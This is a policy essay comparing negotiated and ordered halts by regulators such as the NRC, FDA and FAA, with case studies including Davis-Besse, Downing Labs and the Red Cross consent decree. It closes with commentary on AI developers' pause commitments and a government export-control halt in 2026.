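One reason for a regulator to negotiate a halt it could order is that the target can challenge the order. In its report for 2020, the NRC described two orders connected with the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. The company asked for a hearing on one of them. The other banned a former vice-president from the industry for five years, and a licensing board set aside its immediate effect. Both matters were unresolved at the end of the year. In 2024, by contrast, when three of the NRC's five orders were confirmatory, its enforcement actions led to no hearings.

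The evidence may also be thin when the regulator first wants a firm to stop. Curium's violations were "apparent" when it signed, and the NRC never had to prove them. When evidence is thin, the FDA has more to gain from an agreement than the NRC does, because otherwise it has to persuade a judge. The FDA's very high success rate in court may partly reflect which cases the government files, since it can choose only strong cases and handle doubtful ones with warning letters, so the risk of losing may not be small in every case.

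Preparing a case also takes staff time. Weinman and colleagues describe injunctions as extremely time-consuming to prepare. At the NRC, escalated cases took an average of 101 days in 2024, or 229 days if they had involved the agency's investigators. These averages include cases that ended in confirmatory orders, so they do not show how much time an agreement would save.

Regulators can also reach agreements with people whom the usual rules do not clearly cover. The real estate company with the tritium was not a licensee, and the NRC's guidance did not mention such recipients, but the company acted quickly after receiving a CAL. The NRC Office of the Inspector General thought this flexibility could be very useful, although the agency may have broken its own guidance by sending the letter.

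Agreed halts also burden the regulator, which has to check that the firm is doing what it promised. The same auditors found that NRC staff had trouble locating the letters that closed old CALs, and that the agency could not readily tell which recipients had met all their commitments. The FDA warns its staff about a similar problem with contaminated or mislabelled goods. If the owner corrects them informally, the government pays to check the work, and the owner may ship the goods without correcting them. After a seizure, by contrast, the owner has to post a bond and pay for the FDA's supervision.

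### Managers, time and rivals

The rule treats a firm as a single decision-maker with one set of costs, but managers can have their own reasons. The FDA usually names individual executives in its injunction cases, so a chief executive may want to settle a case that the shareholders would prefer to fight, or to fight one that the company could settle cheaply. Managers can also misjudge p. A company that has ignored several warning letters without consequence may keep assuming that nothing will happen even after the government has decided to sue.

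Timing also affects the decision. An order that might arrive in two years is less frightening than a halt that starts tomorrow, particularly to a firm that is short of cash. But a reactor operator will be dealing with the NRC for decades, and if it refuses a reasonable request, it may face more suspicion at every later inspection. O does not include the effects of that suspicion if it covers only the present halt.

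The most serious omission is competition. A firm that stops alone may lose customers to rivals who continue, and it may not get them back. If this adds 25 to the cost of the agreed halt in the first example, A rises from 40 to 65, and the firm agrees only if the chance of an order exceeds 0.55. If an order would also bind its rivals, the ordered halt costs the firm less, because those rivals can't take its customers in the meantime. If that reduces O from 100 to 60, the threshold rises to about 0.92.

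If O fell below 55 in this example, the firm would refuse to stop voluntarily even if it were certain that an order was coming and had no doubt about the danger. It might want everyone to stop, and lobby for an industry-wide order, while refusing to go first. This matters more for an AI developer in a close race than for a reactor operator whose own plant is damaged. A regulator could make agreement more likely by asking all the competitors at once and making each promise conditional on the others, but every important rival would then have to sign.

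## Does agreement make a halt faster or more flexible?

A regulator that could order a halt may still prefer to negotiate one because it expects an agreement to come sooner and be easier to adjust. Taylor claimed both advantages for confirmatory action letters in 1992, when he described them to NRC staff as flexible tools for settling many kinds of problems in a timely way.

Negotiating sometimes avoids formal procedure and saves time, and an earlier halt sometimes prevents more harm. But much of the procedure that an agreement avoids would have taken place after the halt began, so avoiding it does not make the halt start sooner.

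### The procedure that talks avoid

Both the NRC and the FAA can issue an urgent order first and hear objections afterwards. The firm's consent may spare the agency a later dispute, but even without it the firm would have had to stop while its objections were heard.

Seizures work similarly. A contested seizure case may not reach trial until more than three years after the shipment, so the FDA tells its staff to make sure shipping records survive. Marshals keep the goods off the market while the case awaits trial.

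The case that agreement makes a halt faster is strongest when the alternative is a permanent injunction against a drug maker, because the trial comes before the order. If the FDA's evidence is too weak for a temporary restraining order or a preliminary injunction, the firm can keep producing until the government wins at trial, so a consent decree might stop it much sooner.

Talks also take time. Taylor acknowledged that a CAL might need some negotiation before staff could send it, just as a confirmatory order might. Philips's talks over a consent decree lasted about eighteen months.

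### From first warning to actual stop

The table below shows how long several halts took, from the first serious warning to the day the activity stopped, and includes two orders for comparison. One of the orders closed Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 24 March 1987 the NRC received a tip that control-room operators there were sleeping on duty. An investigator spent a weekend interviewing people and established that there was an immediate danger, according to an NRC letter praising his work. On 31 March the agency ordered the plant's one running reactor to shut down within 36 hours (NRC, *Information Notice No. 87-21*, 1987).

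| Halt | How it began | First serious warning | Stop | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD-11s at UPS and FedEx | Voluntary grounding | Crash, 4 November 2025 | 7 November 2025 | 3 days |
| All U.S.-registered MD-11s | Emergency airworthiness directive | The same crash | 8 November 2025 | 4 days |
| Davis-Besse restart | CAL | Cavity found, 7 March 2002 | Letter of 13 March 2002; reactor already shut | 6 days to the letter |
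| Peach Bottom Unit 3 | Immediately effective order | Tip, 24 March 1987 | Within 36 hours of the order of 31 March | 7 to 9 days |
| ValuJet | Agreement with the FAA | Crash, 11 May 1996 | 17 June 1996 | 37 days |
| Davis-Besse inspection | Promise accepted in place of an order | NRC bulletin, 3 August 2001 | 16 February 2002 | 197 days |
| Downing Labs | Voluntary suspension, then consent decree | FDA inspection findings, April 2013 | October 2015 for sterile drugs; 8 January 2016 for other human drugs | About 2½ years; 2 years 9 months |

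The fastest and slowest halts in the table were both agreed, while the two orders each took less than ten days. The table covers well-documented cases rather than a random sample, and regulators probably save immediate orders for the most obvious dangers. But it does show that agreement is not always faster.

The intervals also depend on what counts as a serious warning. At Peach Bottom, the sleeping had gone on for at least five months before the shutdown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*. The response took about a week, but it would be several months if measured from when the sleeping began. Boeing knew of failed parts on the MD-11 by 2011, and the airlines took about fourteen years from then to stop flying it. The table measures how quickly people acted once the danger was hard to ignore, which is only part of how well they handled it.

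The NRC sent the CAL for Davis-Besse quickly, but the reactor was already shut down. Both reactors at San Onofre were also shut down when the NRC sent its letter there, so neither case shows how fast a CAL can stop a running reactor.

Halting Downing Labs took so long partly because the FDA kept asking the firm to correct its problems voluntarily. According to FDAnews' *Injunction Prohibits Downing From Producing, Distributing Drugs*, the government argued that the firm had proved unwilling or unable to make lasting corrections. In October 2015, inspectors found that it had not looked into failed sterility tests and that some finished drugs were contaminated. Counting from the lawsuit would leave out more than two years of requests and inspections and make consent decrees look very fast.

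How easily the facts could be checked probably explains more of these differences than the choice of instrument does. An investigator could find out in a weekend whether operators were sleeping. The FDA had to keep reinspecting Downing to learn whether its promised corrections had worked. At Davis-Besse in 2001, nobody could inspect the suspect parts properly until the reactor was shut down.

### The shutdown date at Davis-Besse

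In August 2001 the NRC asked the owners of reactors like Davis-Besse to inspect the nozzles, the metal tubes that pass through the reactor lid, for cracks by 31 December or justify waiting. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it refuelled Davis-Besse at the end of March. Travers, in *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01*, recorded that on 21 November he had told the commissioners of a plan to issue an immediately effective order requiring a shutdown by 31 December. On 30 November FirstEnergy promised to shut down by 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler until then and take other precautions. The NRC staff accepted and dropped the order. On 7 March, with the reactor shut down, workers found the cavity in its lid.

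The bargain let the reactor run 47 days longer than the order would have. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, NRC staff multiplied the yearly chance that a nozzle would fail and release coolant (1 in 50) by the chance that such a leak would damage the core (about 1 in 370). They put the added risk of core damage over the seven weeks at about 1 in 200,000, ten times the limit that NRC guidance suggested for relaxing a plant's technical requirements. GAO's consultants thought the estimate was too low, mainly because it ignored corrosion. One NRC official called the precautions "window dressing", since a few weeks at a slightly lower temperature would hardly slow crack growth.

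The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, defended the staff after the agency's inspector general criticised the delay. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*, Meserve (2003) replied that the staff had not known about the corrosion, and that judging them by it was "Monday-morning quarterbacking". They had to decide whether cracked nozzles made seven more weeks of operation too dangerous, and the relevant experts had agreed that they did not. When workers inspected the nozzles, they found cracks within the range that staff had predicted, and none was an immediate hazard.

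This is a good answer to the charge that the NRC knowingly left a badly corroded reactor running. It is a weaker answer to the charge that the staff should have known more, because GAO's consultants pointed out that French plants had found boric acid corrosion during the previous decade. Either way, the reactor ran longer than it would have under the order.

That comparison holds only if the NRC would have issued the order, which is disputed. The official responsible for the order told the inspector general that he had never intended to issue it, because he lacked a regulatory basis. Meserve had no doubt that the agency would have gone ahead if FirstEnergy had failed to justify a later date. The talks brought the shutdown forward by about six weeks if the official was right, since the realistic alternative was then FirstEnergy's own date of 31 March, but delayed it by about seven weeks if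 Meserve was right.

### When an earlier halt prevents harm

In its estimate, the NRC assumed that the risk built up with each week of operation. On that assumption, a quicker letter reduces harm if the reactor is still running, but not if it is already shut.

Stopping can also cause harm. A sudden halt at Genzyme's Allston plant would probably have caused another drug shortage, so the slower halt in its consent decree was probably safer, at least for patients who had no other treatment.

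A regulator that needs a promise by the evening may also accept a vague one. UPS and FedEx named no exact restart condition for their MD-11s, but this mattered little because the FAA set one the next day. A firm that no regulator could order to stop would have to choose its own condition later, when it was losing money and had more reason to choose an easy one.

### Narrower halts and staged restarts

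An agreement can tailor a halt to the problem. Westinghouse had to hold back only some of its uranium processing, and Philips could keep supplying devices that patients needed. A firm usually knows its own operations better than the regulator does, so it can suggest a way to remove the danger without closing everything. But it also has a reason to suggest the cheapest version, as when FirstEnergy offered to run slightly cooler.

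Orders can be flexible too. The NRC let Peach Bottom restart two years after closing it, but the plant's managers had to complete a checklist of technical items before it could reach full power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The FAA's order on the MD-11 also left the repair method open. An agreement makes it easier for the firm to propose such terms, but an authority can include them without the firm's agreement.

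### Changing the terms

The clearest advantage of a CAL is that the parties can change it without involving anyone else. Taylor's standard form required a licensee to give written notice of a new schedule but not to get the NRC's permission. If the NRC disliked the new schedule, it could object or issue an order. An airline that has grounded its own planes does not have to give notice of a change.

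A consent decree gives most of this flexibility to the government. In the Downing decree, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas let the FDA demand new corrective steps by letter. The firm could take longer than the usual 30 days to fix a problem its auditor found only if the FDA approved the new schedule in writing. The parties had to go back to the judge to change the decree itself.

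#### The Rufo test

The leading case on when a judge should agree to such a change concerned a jail in Boston. In 1979 local officials and the inmates agreed to a decree requiring the officials to build a new jail with single cells. The inmate population then grew far beyond the forecast, and in 1989 the sheriff asked to put two men in each of 197 cells. The district court refused. It relied on an older case about meat packers, *United States v. Swift & Co.*, and required the sheriff to show a "grievous wrong".

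In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was too strict for decrees that reform public institutions. The party seeking a change must instead show two things:

1. There has been a significant change in the facts or the law.
2. The proposed modification is suitably tailored to that change.

A change in the facts may justify modifying a consent decree if it makes compliance substantially more onerous, if unforeseen obstacles make the decree unworkable, or if enforcing it unchanged would harm the public interest. Inconvenience is not enough. A party that foresaw the difficulty when it signed ordinarily cannot get the decree modified unless it meets a heavy burden of showing that it agreed in good faith and made a reasonable effort to comply.

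A drug maker that found its outside expert more expensive than it had hoped would probably lose under this test. Its case would be stronger if a competitor's factory closed unexpectedly, leaving patients short of a drug that the decree kept off the market. But a court might not apply *Rufo* at all. Goldfarb (1997), in *Keeping Rufo in Its Cell*, found the lower courts divided over how far the test extended beyond institutional reform cases.

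Even a flexible test can be slow to apply. The sheriff filed his request in July 1989, and in 1992 the Supreme Court only sent the case back for the district court to reconsider. A licensee that wanted to change a date in its CAL could have done so the same day.

Some of the sheriff's opponents argued that making decrees easier to change would discourage people from settling. The Court disagreed, because people who settle still avoid the risk of losing, and a judge can also modify an order made after a trial. By the same reasoning, the FDA would probably keep negotiating decrees even if firms could reopen them somewhat more easily.

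### The danger of quiet changes

A court's slowness protects people who depend on the original terms. The sheriff had to explain why he wanted to put two men in a cell, and the inmates could oppose him before a judge. When a licensee tells the NRC that it will finish its repairs three months late, the plant's neighbours have no comparable right to object. The change may be sensible, but only the officials who negotiated the letter can reject it, and they may not want to admit that the original agreement was too optimistic.

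The agreement on Davis-Besse's shutdown shows how informal terms can turn out weaker than a regulator believed. NRC staff understood that FirstEnergy would dedicate an operator to starting safety equipment by hand if a nozzle failed, and they thought this would significantly reduce the risk. GAO reported that the agency learned only after approving the delay that the operator would have other duties. According to Meserve, the two sides quickly resolved the misunderstanding and it did not affect the staff's assessment of the risk. He accepted that the staff should have made sure both sides understood the precautions in detail, and should have documented the reasons for their decision earlier. The staff did not send FirstEnergy their full assessment until December 2002, a year after accepting its offer.

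A regulator could reduce this danger and still use informal agreements if it published each change to a CAL, with the reason for it, and required its own written consent before any date moved. The letter would then be a little slower to change, but still far quicker than a decree.

### Fast, flexible or both

Of these instruments, only a voluntary grounding is reliably both fast and flexible, because a single company decides when to stop and when to resume. That flexibility is also its main weakness, since the airline can relax its own terms whenever the cost becomes uncomfortable. A confirmatory action letter is quick to write and easy to change. It can be a good way to keep a reactor shut while the NRC stands ready to issue an order, but these cases offer little evidence that it stops a running reactor sooner than an order would.

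A consent decree is usually slow to reach and hard for a firm to loosen afterwards. Its value is that it holds the firm to its promises for years. An immediately effective order can be as fast as an agreement when the facts are clear, and the authority can still lift it in stages.

Issuing a CAL first and a confirmatory order later, as Taylor suggested for urgent cases, could combine speed with legal force. The letter can be short because it only has to last until the order is ready. But once the plant is safely shut, nobody may feel much urgency about writing the order, as may have happened at Davis-Besse.

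## What happens when a promise to stop is broken

The longer a halt lasts, the more a firm pays for keeping its promise, and the more tempting it becomes to resume early. Let G be what the firm would gain by resuming early, q the chance that it is caught, and L what it would lose if caught. A firm that thinks only about money stays stopped while

G < q × L

Suppose G is $30 million and L is $50 million. If q is 0.9, the expected loss is $45 million, which exceeds G, so the promise holds. If q is 0.2, the expected loss is $10 million, and the firm does better by breaking its word. The firm breaks even when q is 0.6.

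A promise can fail because nobody is checking or because the penalty is too small, and the two faults need different cures:

| G | q | L | q × L | Result | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.9 | 50 | 45 | Kept | – |
| 30 | 0.2 | 50 | 10 | Broken | Better checking, or a loss above 150 |
| 30 | 0.9 | 20 | 18 | Broken | A loss above 33; better checking cannot help |

In the last row, the firm would gain from breaking its promise even if it were certain to be caught, so hiring more inspectors would waste money.

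L is everything the firm loses, including fines, legal fees and customers, and it is smaller if the loss comes later. At a discount rate of 8 per cent a year, a fine of 50 that arrives after seven years is worth about 29 today. If G is 30, that fine would not deter the firm from breaking its promise even if q were 1.

An authority can also reduce G. If it can quickly stop the firm again, the firm has little time to profit from breaking its promise.

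### Broken confirmatory action letters

The NRC's power to stop a plant quickly is probably the main reason a confirmatory action letter (CAL) can keep a reactor shut. A licensee can hardly restart a reactor in secret, because the NRC stations inspectors at operating plants and the licensee must report any departure from its commitments in advance. Suppose running the reactor earns 1 a day and the licensee considers restarting 30 days early. If the NRC orders it to shut down again after two days, G is 2 instead of 30. With q at 0.9, any loss above about 2.2 then makes restarting early a bad choice, so the letter can work without a fine of its own.

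Promises about training, audits or maintenance are harder to check. Under the NRC's *Follow-Up on Traditional Enforcement Actions* (2026), a procedure in force since April, inspectors check whether a licensee's actions meet the commitments in a CAL. There seems to be no public count of how many licensees have broken these letters, and judging by its records in 2012, the NRC could hardly have produced one then. The commissioners did have to consider a broken CAL in the Wrangler Laboratories case, but one case is little evidence of how often this happens.

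If a licensee misses a commitment, the NRC can turn that commitment into an order, which takes away the freedom the licensee had under an informal promise. If the licensee also fails to answer a demand for information on time, the NRC will consider an order to modify, suspend or revoke the licence, according to the NRC's *Enforcement Manual* (2024).

The NRC sometimes imposes a larger fine for a problem that it finds itself. In the manual's example, a plant no longer matches the safety report describing its design, and the fine doubles if the NRC, rather than the licensee, discovers the mismatch. Doubling L has the same effect on the rule as doubling q, so the larger fine partly makes up for the problems that inspectors miss.

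### How contempt works

When a firm breaks a consent decree, the government can seek a finding of civil or criminal contempt. Civil contempt is meant to make the firm obey. The FDA manual describes it as a monetary penalty, or confinement of the individual defendants, that lasts until they meet the decree's terms. Criminal contempt punishes what the defendants have already done, and they can't escape it by complying afterwards.

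Civil contempt also requires less proof than criminal contempt. For civil contempt, the government generally needs clear and convincing evidence that the defendant broke a clear order, and it does not have to show that the breach was deliberate. For criminal contempt, it has to prove a wilful breach beyond a reasonable doubt.

Civil contempt works well against a drug maker that is still producing in breach of its decree, because the firm can end the penalty by stopping. It is much less effective against a firm that reopened for a month, sold what it made and closed again before the hearing. Courts can order compensation in civil cases, but to punish a breach that is over, the government normally needs criminal contempt or a payment that the firm agreed to in advance.

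Agreed payments also avoid a problem that arose in *International Union, United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994). During a miners' strike in Virginia, a judge announced fixed fines for each future breach of an injunction, and the union breached it repeatedly. The Supreme Court held that fines of $52 million for those breaches were criminal, so the union had been entitled to a jury trial. A drug maker that accepts liquidated damages in a decree has much less room to object when the FDA demands payment because, unlike the union, it agreed to the payments in advance.

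FDA staff have to prepare for a possible contempt case long before they seek one. When they visit a firm, they give its managers a copy of the decree and document that they did. Once a firm has reopened, they are supposed to inspect it after three or four months, then every quarter until it has complied continuously for a year, and at least annually after that. Annual visits leave a firm plenty of time to breach the decree unnoticed, so the outside auditors that many decrees require become more important.

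Contempt is one of several responses the FDA can combine. If a reopened firm falls out of compliance again, the government can ask the court to close it under the decree's shutdown terms until it has corrected the problem and someone has verified the correction. The FDA can also seek a seizure or refer the case for prosecution. Under the Supreme Court's Park doctrine, a court can convict a responsible executive of a misdemeanour under food and drug law without proof that the executive intended or knew about the violation. A later violation by the same person is a felony. Managers may therefore worry more about the risk to themselves than about a fine the company could easily afford.

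### Fining the American Red Cross

The American Red Cross spent more than 22 years under a consent decree covering its blood services. The case is a good test of penalties but an imperfect test of halts, because the decree required the Red Cross to improve its work without closing its blood centres. The Red Cross provided about 45 per cent of the nation's blood in 2003, according to the FDA's magazine (Rados, 2003), so the FDA could hardly have threatened to shut it down.

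#### Ten years without fines

The government sued on 7 May 1993, and the court entered the decree five days later. The Red Cross agreed to put managers clearly in charge of quality in every region, improve training and computer systems, and investigate and report problems. When the FDA inspected the Red Cross's biomedical headquarters in 2000, it found that the organization could not track blood products well enough to recall them quickly and did not keep an accurate record of donors it had told not to give blood.

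Talks with the Red Cross failed, and on 13 December 2001 the government asked the court to hold it in contempt, according to the FDA's *American National Red Cross Consent Decree*. The judge did not rule on contempt. The court told the two sides to work out an agreement, the Los Angeles Times' *Red Cross Agrees to Closer FDA Oversight* reported. During those talks, the FDA cited more than 200 violations and deficiencies in another inspection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Faults Red Cross’ Handling of Blood Supply*. The talks produced an amended decree in April 2003. The Red Cross neither admitted nor denied the government's allegations.

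The government therefore waited more than eight years to seek contempt and needed another 16 months to get a new agreement. Inspectors kept finding violations, so q was fairly high. The weakness was in L, because the decree set no fixed fines and the FDA had to choose between another inspection report and a major court case.

#### Fines after 2003

The amended decree let the FDA fine the Red Cross up to $10,000 for a violation and $10,000 a day, and up to $50,000 for a single unit of blood. Mark McClellan, then head of the FDA, called these penalties an important new incentive.

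The FDA (2003) imposed a fine within five months, after the Red Cross submitted an inadequate operating procedure. It charged $8,500 a day for 61 days instead of the full $10,000, because the Red Cross had a new president and this appeared to be its first violation of the amended decree. FDA letters (2004, 2005) set the next two fines in the table. The later amounts come from Infection Control Today, Fox News (2015), Infection Control Today's *FDA Fines American Red Cross for Failures to Meet Blood-Safety Laws* (2010) and the Center for Health Journalism's *American Red Cross Fined $9.6 Million for Unsafe Blood Collection*.

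| When | Fine | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | $518,500 | Inadequate operating procedure |
| February 2004 | $450,000 | Inadequate procedure for managing its compliance programme |
| 2005 | $3.4 million | Release of unsuitable blood products |
| 2006 | $4.2 million | Further blood-safety violations |
| November 2006 | $5.7 million | Problems found at a New York facility in 2005 |
| June 2010 | $16.2 million | Mismanaged blood products; manufacturing violations |
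| After June 2010 | $9.6 million | Problems found in inspections in 2010 |

These seven fines come to about $40 million. The total for all fines was more than $47 million, according to The NonProfit Times' *Red Cross Gets Blood Consent Decree Lifted*. That averages less than $4 million a year, or about 0.2 per cent of the $1.9 billion the Red Cross took in from blood services in 2014. Schering-Plough, a drug maker, gave up $500 million in past profits under its 2002 decree, according to Weinman and colleagues, but this was not a penalty for breaking the decree.

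The FDA (2010) explained most of the June 2010 fine in a letter that shows two weaknesses in the penalties, delay and a cap. Part of the fine was for blood that the Red Cross had released in 2003, seven years earlier. For the less dangerous releases, the FDA could charge up to $5,000 per unit, but for no more than 100 units in any one event. The letter covered 7,359 unsuitable blood components, such as red cells or platelets, and the FDA could charge for only 2,096 of them. It fined the Red Cross $500,000, the most the cap allowed, for one event in the Carolinas in which staff had not performed syphilis tests properly.

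The FDA became stricter within these limits. Its fine averaged about $2,400 for each component it charged for in 2005 and about $4,700, close to the maximum, in 2010. It raised some charges because similar mistakes had kept happening. By 2008 it may also have been considering penalties beyond the decree. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Red Cross Struggles to Improve Blood Collection* (2008) cited a New York Times report that the head of the FDA had gone to a board meeting that January and warned members they could face criminal charges. The Times report relied on three anonymous Red Cross officials.

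#### Whether the Red Cross improved

The Red Cross probably did improve, but slowly. In 2010 the FDA acknowledged that the Red Cross had standardised its procedures, upgraded its national testing laboratories and increased oversight, but still wanted swift progress on every remaining issue. The agency had found no evidence that the violations had endangered any patients. The court ended the decree in December 2015, after what the FDA considered five years without significant failures to comply.

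That last judgement is hard to reconcile with the FDA's *Adverse Determination Letter* (2013), which the agency sent about halfway through the five years. Inspectors had found that the Red Cross had left thousands of known duplicate donor records uninvestigated for two years, which could let someone barred in one region give blood in another. The FDA called the violations significant and said it could have imposed a fine, but it ordered monthly progress reports instead. The agency may later have been satisfied with the Red Cross's response, or it may have judged the five years as a whole. In both cases, the end of the decree is weaker evidence of good performance than it appears.

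It is also hard to tell how much the fines contributed. The FDA's 2010 fine fell from $3.1 million for violations in 2006 to $80,000 for those in 2008, but this does not show a sudden improvement, because the letter left out recalls that the FDA had already penalised and any that it had not yet classified by September 2008. Over the same period the Red Cross changed its leaders and computer systems and was under constant inspection, and nobody can observe what it would have done without the fines. Serious violations continued for at least seven years after the fines began.

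The Red Cross case may make consent decrees look weaker than they would be at enforcing a halt. The Red Cross had to handle millions of donations correctly every year, whereas an inspector can usually tell whether a factory that is supposed to be closed is making drugs. A firm that restarts deliberately also finds it harder to blame poor systems.

### Returning early from a voluntary grounding

An airline that grounds its planes and then flies them again too soon breaks its promise publicly, because anyone can track most commercial flights online. Here q is close to 1, but the legal part of L is zero, because nobody can punish UPS or FedEx merely for ending a grounding they chose. Flying a plane that was not airworthy would still be illegal, but the FAA would have to prove that the plane was not airworthy, and the broken promise would not be enough to prove it.

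Once the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, its regulations say that an operator commits a violation each time it flies a plane that does not meet the directive, so ten flights before the plane complies are ten violations. The FAA no longer has to prove that the particular plane was unsafe.

### Evidence on promises without sanctions

Halts are too rare and too different from one another for a good statistical comparison of kept and broken promises. Research on pollution provides a larger sample. In the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the American chemical industry's trade association started a programme called Responsible Care. Members promised to follow codes covering areas including pollution prevention and plant safety. In the early years, the association set no explicit penalties for breaking the codes and did not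 require outside certification.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox followed, from 1987 to 1996, 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They used the facilities' own reports of toxic releases, weighted by toxicity, and compared each facility with others of its size and line of business. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the programme. Pollution was falling across the industry, but King and Lenox found no evidence that joining sped this up, and members appear to have improved more slowly than non-members.

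Firms chose whether to join, so the members might have done even worse without the programme. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to account for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), which covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They predicted whether a plant's owner would join from the characteristics of the owner's other plants, which should have had little direct effect on pollution at that plant. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. If their method works, the firms' choice to join does not explain the earlier result.

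But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two economists estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by about 69 per cent, or roughly three accidents a year for every 100 plants. One plausible explanation is that preventing accidents was largely in the firm's own interest, since an explosion damages its plant and becomes widely known, while the firm bears little of the harm from routine pollution. The trade association has since added outside certification, so none of these results describes the current programme.

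In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied when such promises change what firms do. They looked at American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had reported their own violations to the Environmental Protection Agency, under a policy that reduced penalties for firms that found, disclosed and corrected them. Short and Toffel treated self-reporting as a commitment to self-regulate and checked whether compliance then improved. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had a poor compliance record.

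This supports the NRC's practice of reserving confirmatory action letters for licensees it trusts. It is less encouraging for the FDA, which usually seeks consent decrees from firms that have already failed to keep promises.

Short and Toffel also found that facilities kept their commitments more often when they had made them without an explicit threat. A credible threat makes a firm more likely to agree to a halt, but on this evidence the firm may then be less committed to keeping it. Regulators may also threaten the firms they trust least, which would partly explain the finding. Either way, an authority that gets a firm to sign by threatening an order should expect to check more afterwards.

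The study is a limited guide to halts because a promise to police oneself is vaguer than a promise to stop, and so easier to keep only on paper. The facilities also volunteered, and regulators chose which ones to watch, so the differences may partly reflect the kinds of firm involved.

### Whether reputation and liability are enough

Some would answer that a firm has plenty to lose even if breaking the promise carries no legal penalty. Customers may leave, insurers may charge more, and victims can sue if the early restart causes an accident. These losses all belong in L, and they may be enough to make an airline that fears a second crash keep its promise.

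Liability is a limited deterrent because it applies only if something goes wrong. Suppose an early restart has a 1 in 100 chance of causing an accident that would cost the firm 500. The expected liability is 5, far below a gain of 30 from restarting early. If the accident would do 5,000 of damage but the firm is worth only 500, its expected liability is still about 5, while the total expected harm is 50. Steven Shavell analysed this gap in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). The gap is widest for the disasters that halts are most needed to prevent.

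Damage to reputation takes effect before legal sanctions do, but only if outsiders find out about the breach and can take their business elsewhere. Consumer-protection law may sometimes apply to a deceptive public promise, including an AI developer's, but that is a legal sanction. The Red Cross had years of bad publicity about its blood. Its share of the national supply fell from about 45 per cent in 2003 to 37 per cent in 2015, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing and bad publicity may not have been the cause. Hospitals that needed blood immediately could not always wait for a supplier with a better record.

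## AI developers' pauses in 2026

No American agency licenses AI developers as the NRC licenses reactor operators, so a developer that breaks a promise to pause may lose little except its reputation. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, stopped or delayed work several times in 2026. The US government ordered one of these halts and requested another, and the companies decided on the rest themselves.

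### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company intends to handle the dangers of its models, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that pledge in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical essay, Anthropic replaced it with regular risk reports, outside expert review in certain cases, and a roadmap of goals that the company called ambitious but nonbinding.

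Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, less careful ones may reach the most powerful systems first. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts that in June the company offered to slow down, but only if its leading competitors verifiably did the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great and that he believes it can be built safely. He added that the company would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

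Roger Dearnaley put rough numbers on this reasoning in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. In his example, Anthropic thinks things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if it moves quickly but only 60 per cent if a rival gets there first, so stopping for good would lower the chance from 80 to 60 per cent.

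A short delay is a different bet. Suppose it would raise Anthropic's own chance from 80 to 85 per cent, and let r be the probability that a rival overtakes the company because of it. The delay is worth making if

85 × (1 − r) + 60 × r > 80

which is true when r is below 0.2. A company with a comfortable lead could therefore refuse to stop indefinitely and still have good reason to wait a few weeks. Anthropic's new policy allows for this, since it no longer expects to pause when it lacks a significant lead. But the company supplies every number in the calculation, including the estimate that it is safer than its rivals.

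Critics doubt that Anthropic would ever stop on these terms. Tech Trenches, a software developer's newsletter, called the June offer a pledge "that never has to be kept", because at least one rival will always refuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would notice if AI could no longer be built safely, or why he thinks he would then stop.

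SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024, when an earlier revision replaced some numerical thresholds with vaguer ones, and to 1.7 a year later. Those grades show that Anthropic's commitments had been getting less precise since well before February, but they don't assess the removal of the pledge.

As critics say, an offer to pause that depends on every rival's verified agreement has little practical effect for now. The old pledge was also weaker than it looked, because Anthropic could delete it without asking anyone. A reactor operator can also abandon a commitment in a confirmatory action letter, but it must warn the NRC first. The main loss in February was a published rule that outsiders could have used to argue that the company should be pausing.

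OpenAI said in August that it was also rewriting its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had recently concluded that Astra, a model it was about to release, might have reached the framework's critical threshold for cybersecurity. Rules written for weaker models may well need changing when stronger ones arrive. But that is also when the rules start to burden the company, and at both companies the people who bear that burden control what the rules say.

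### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems against attack. On 12 June the government placed both under export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology.

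Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the directive required the company to keep the models from foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

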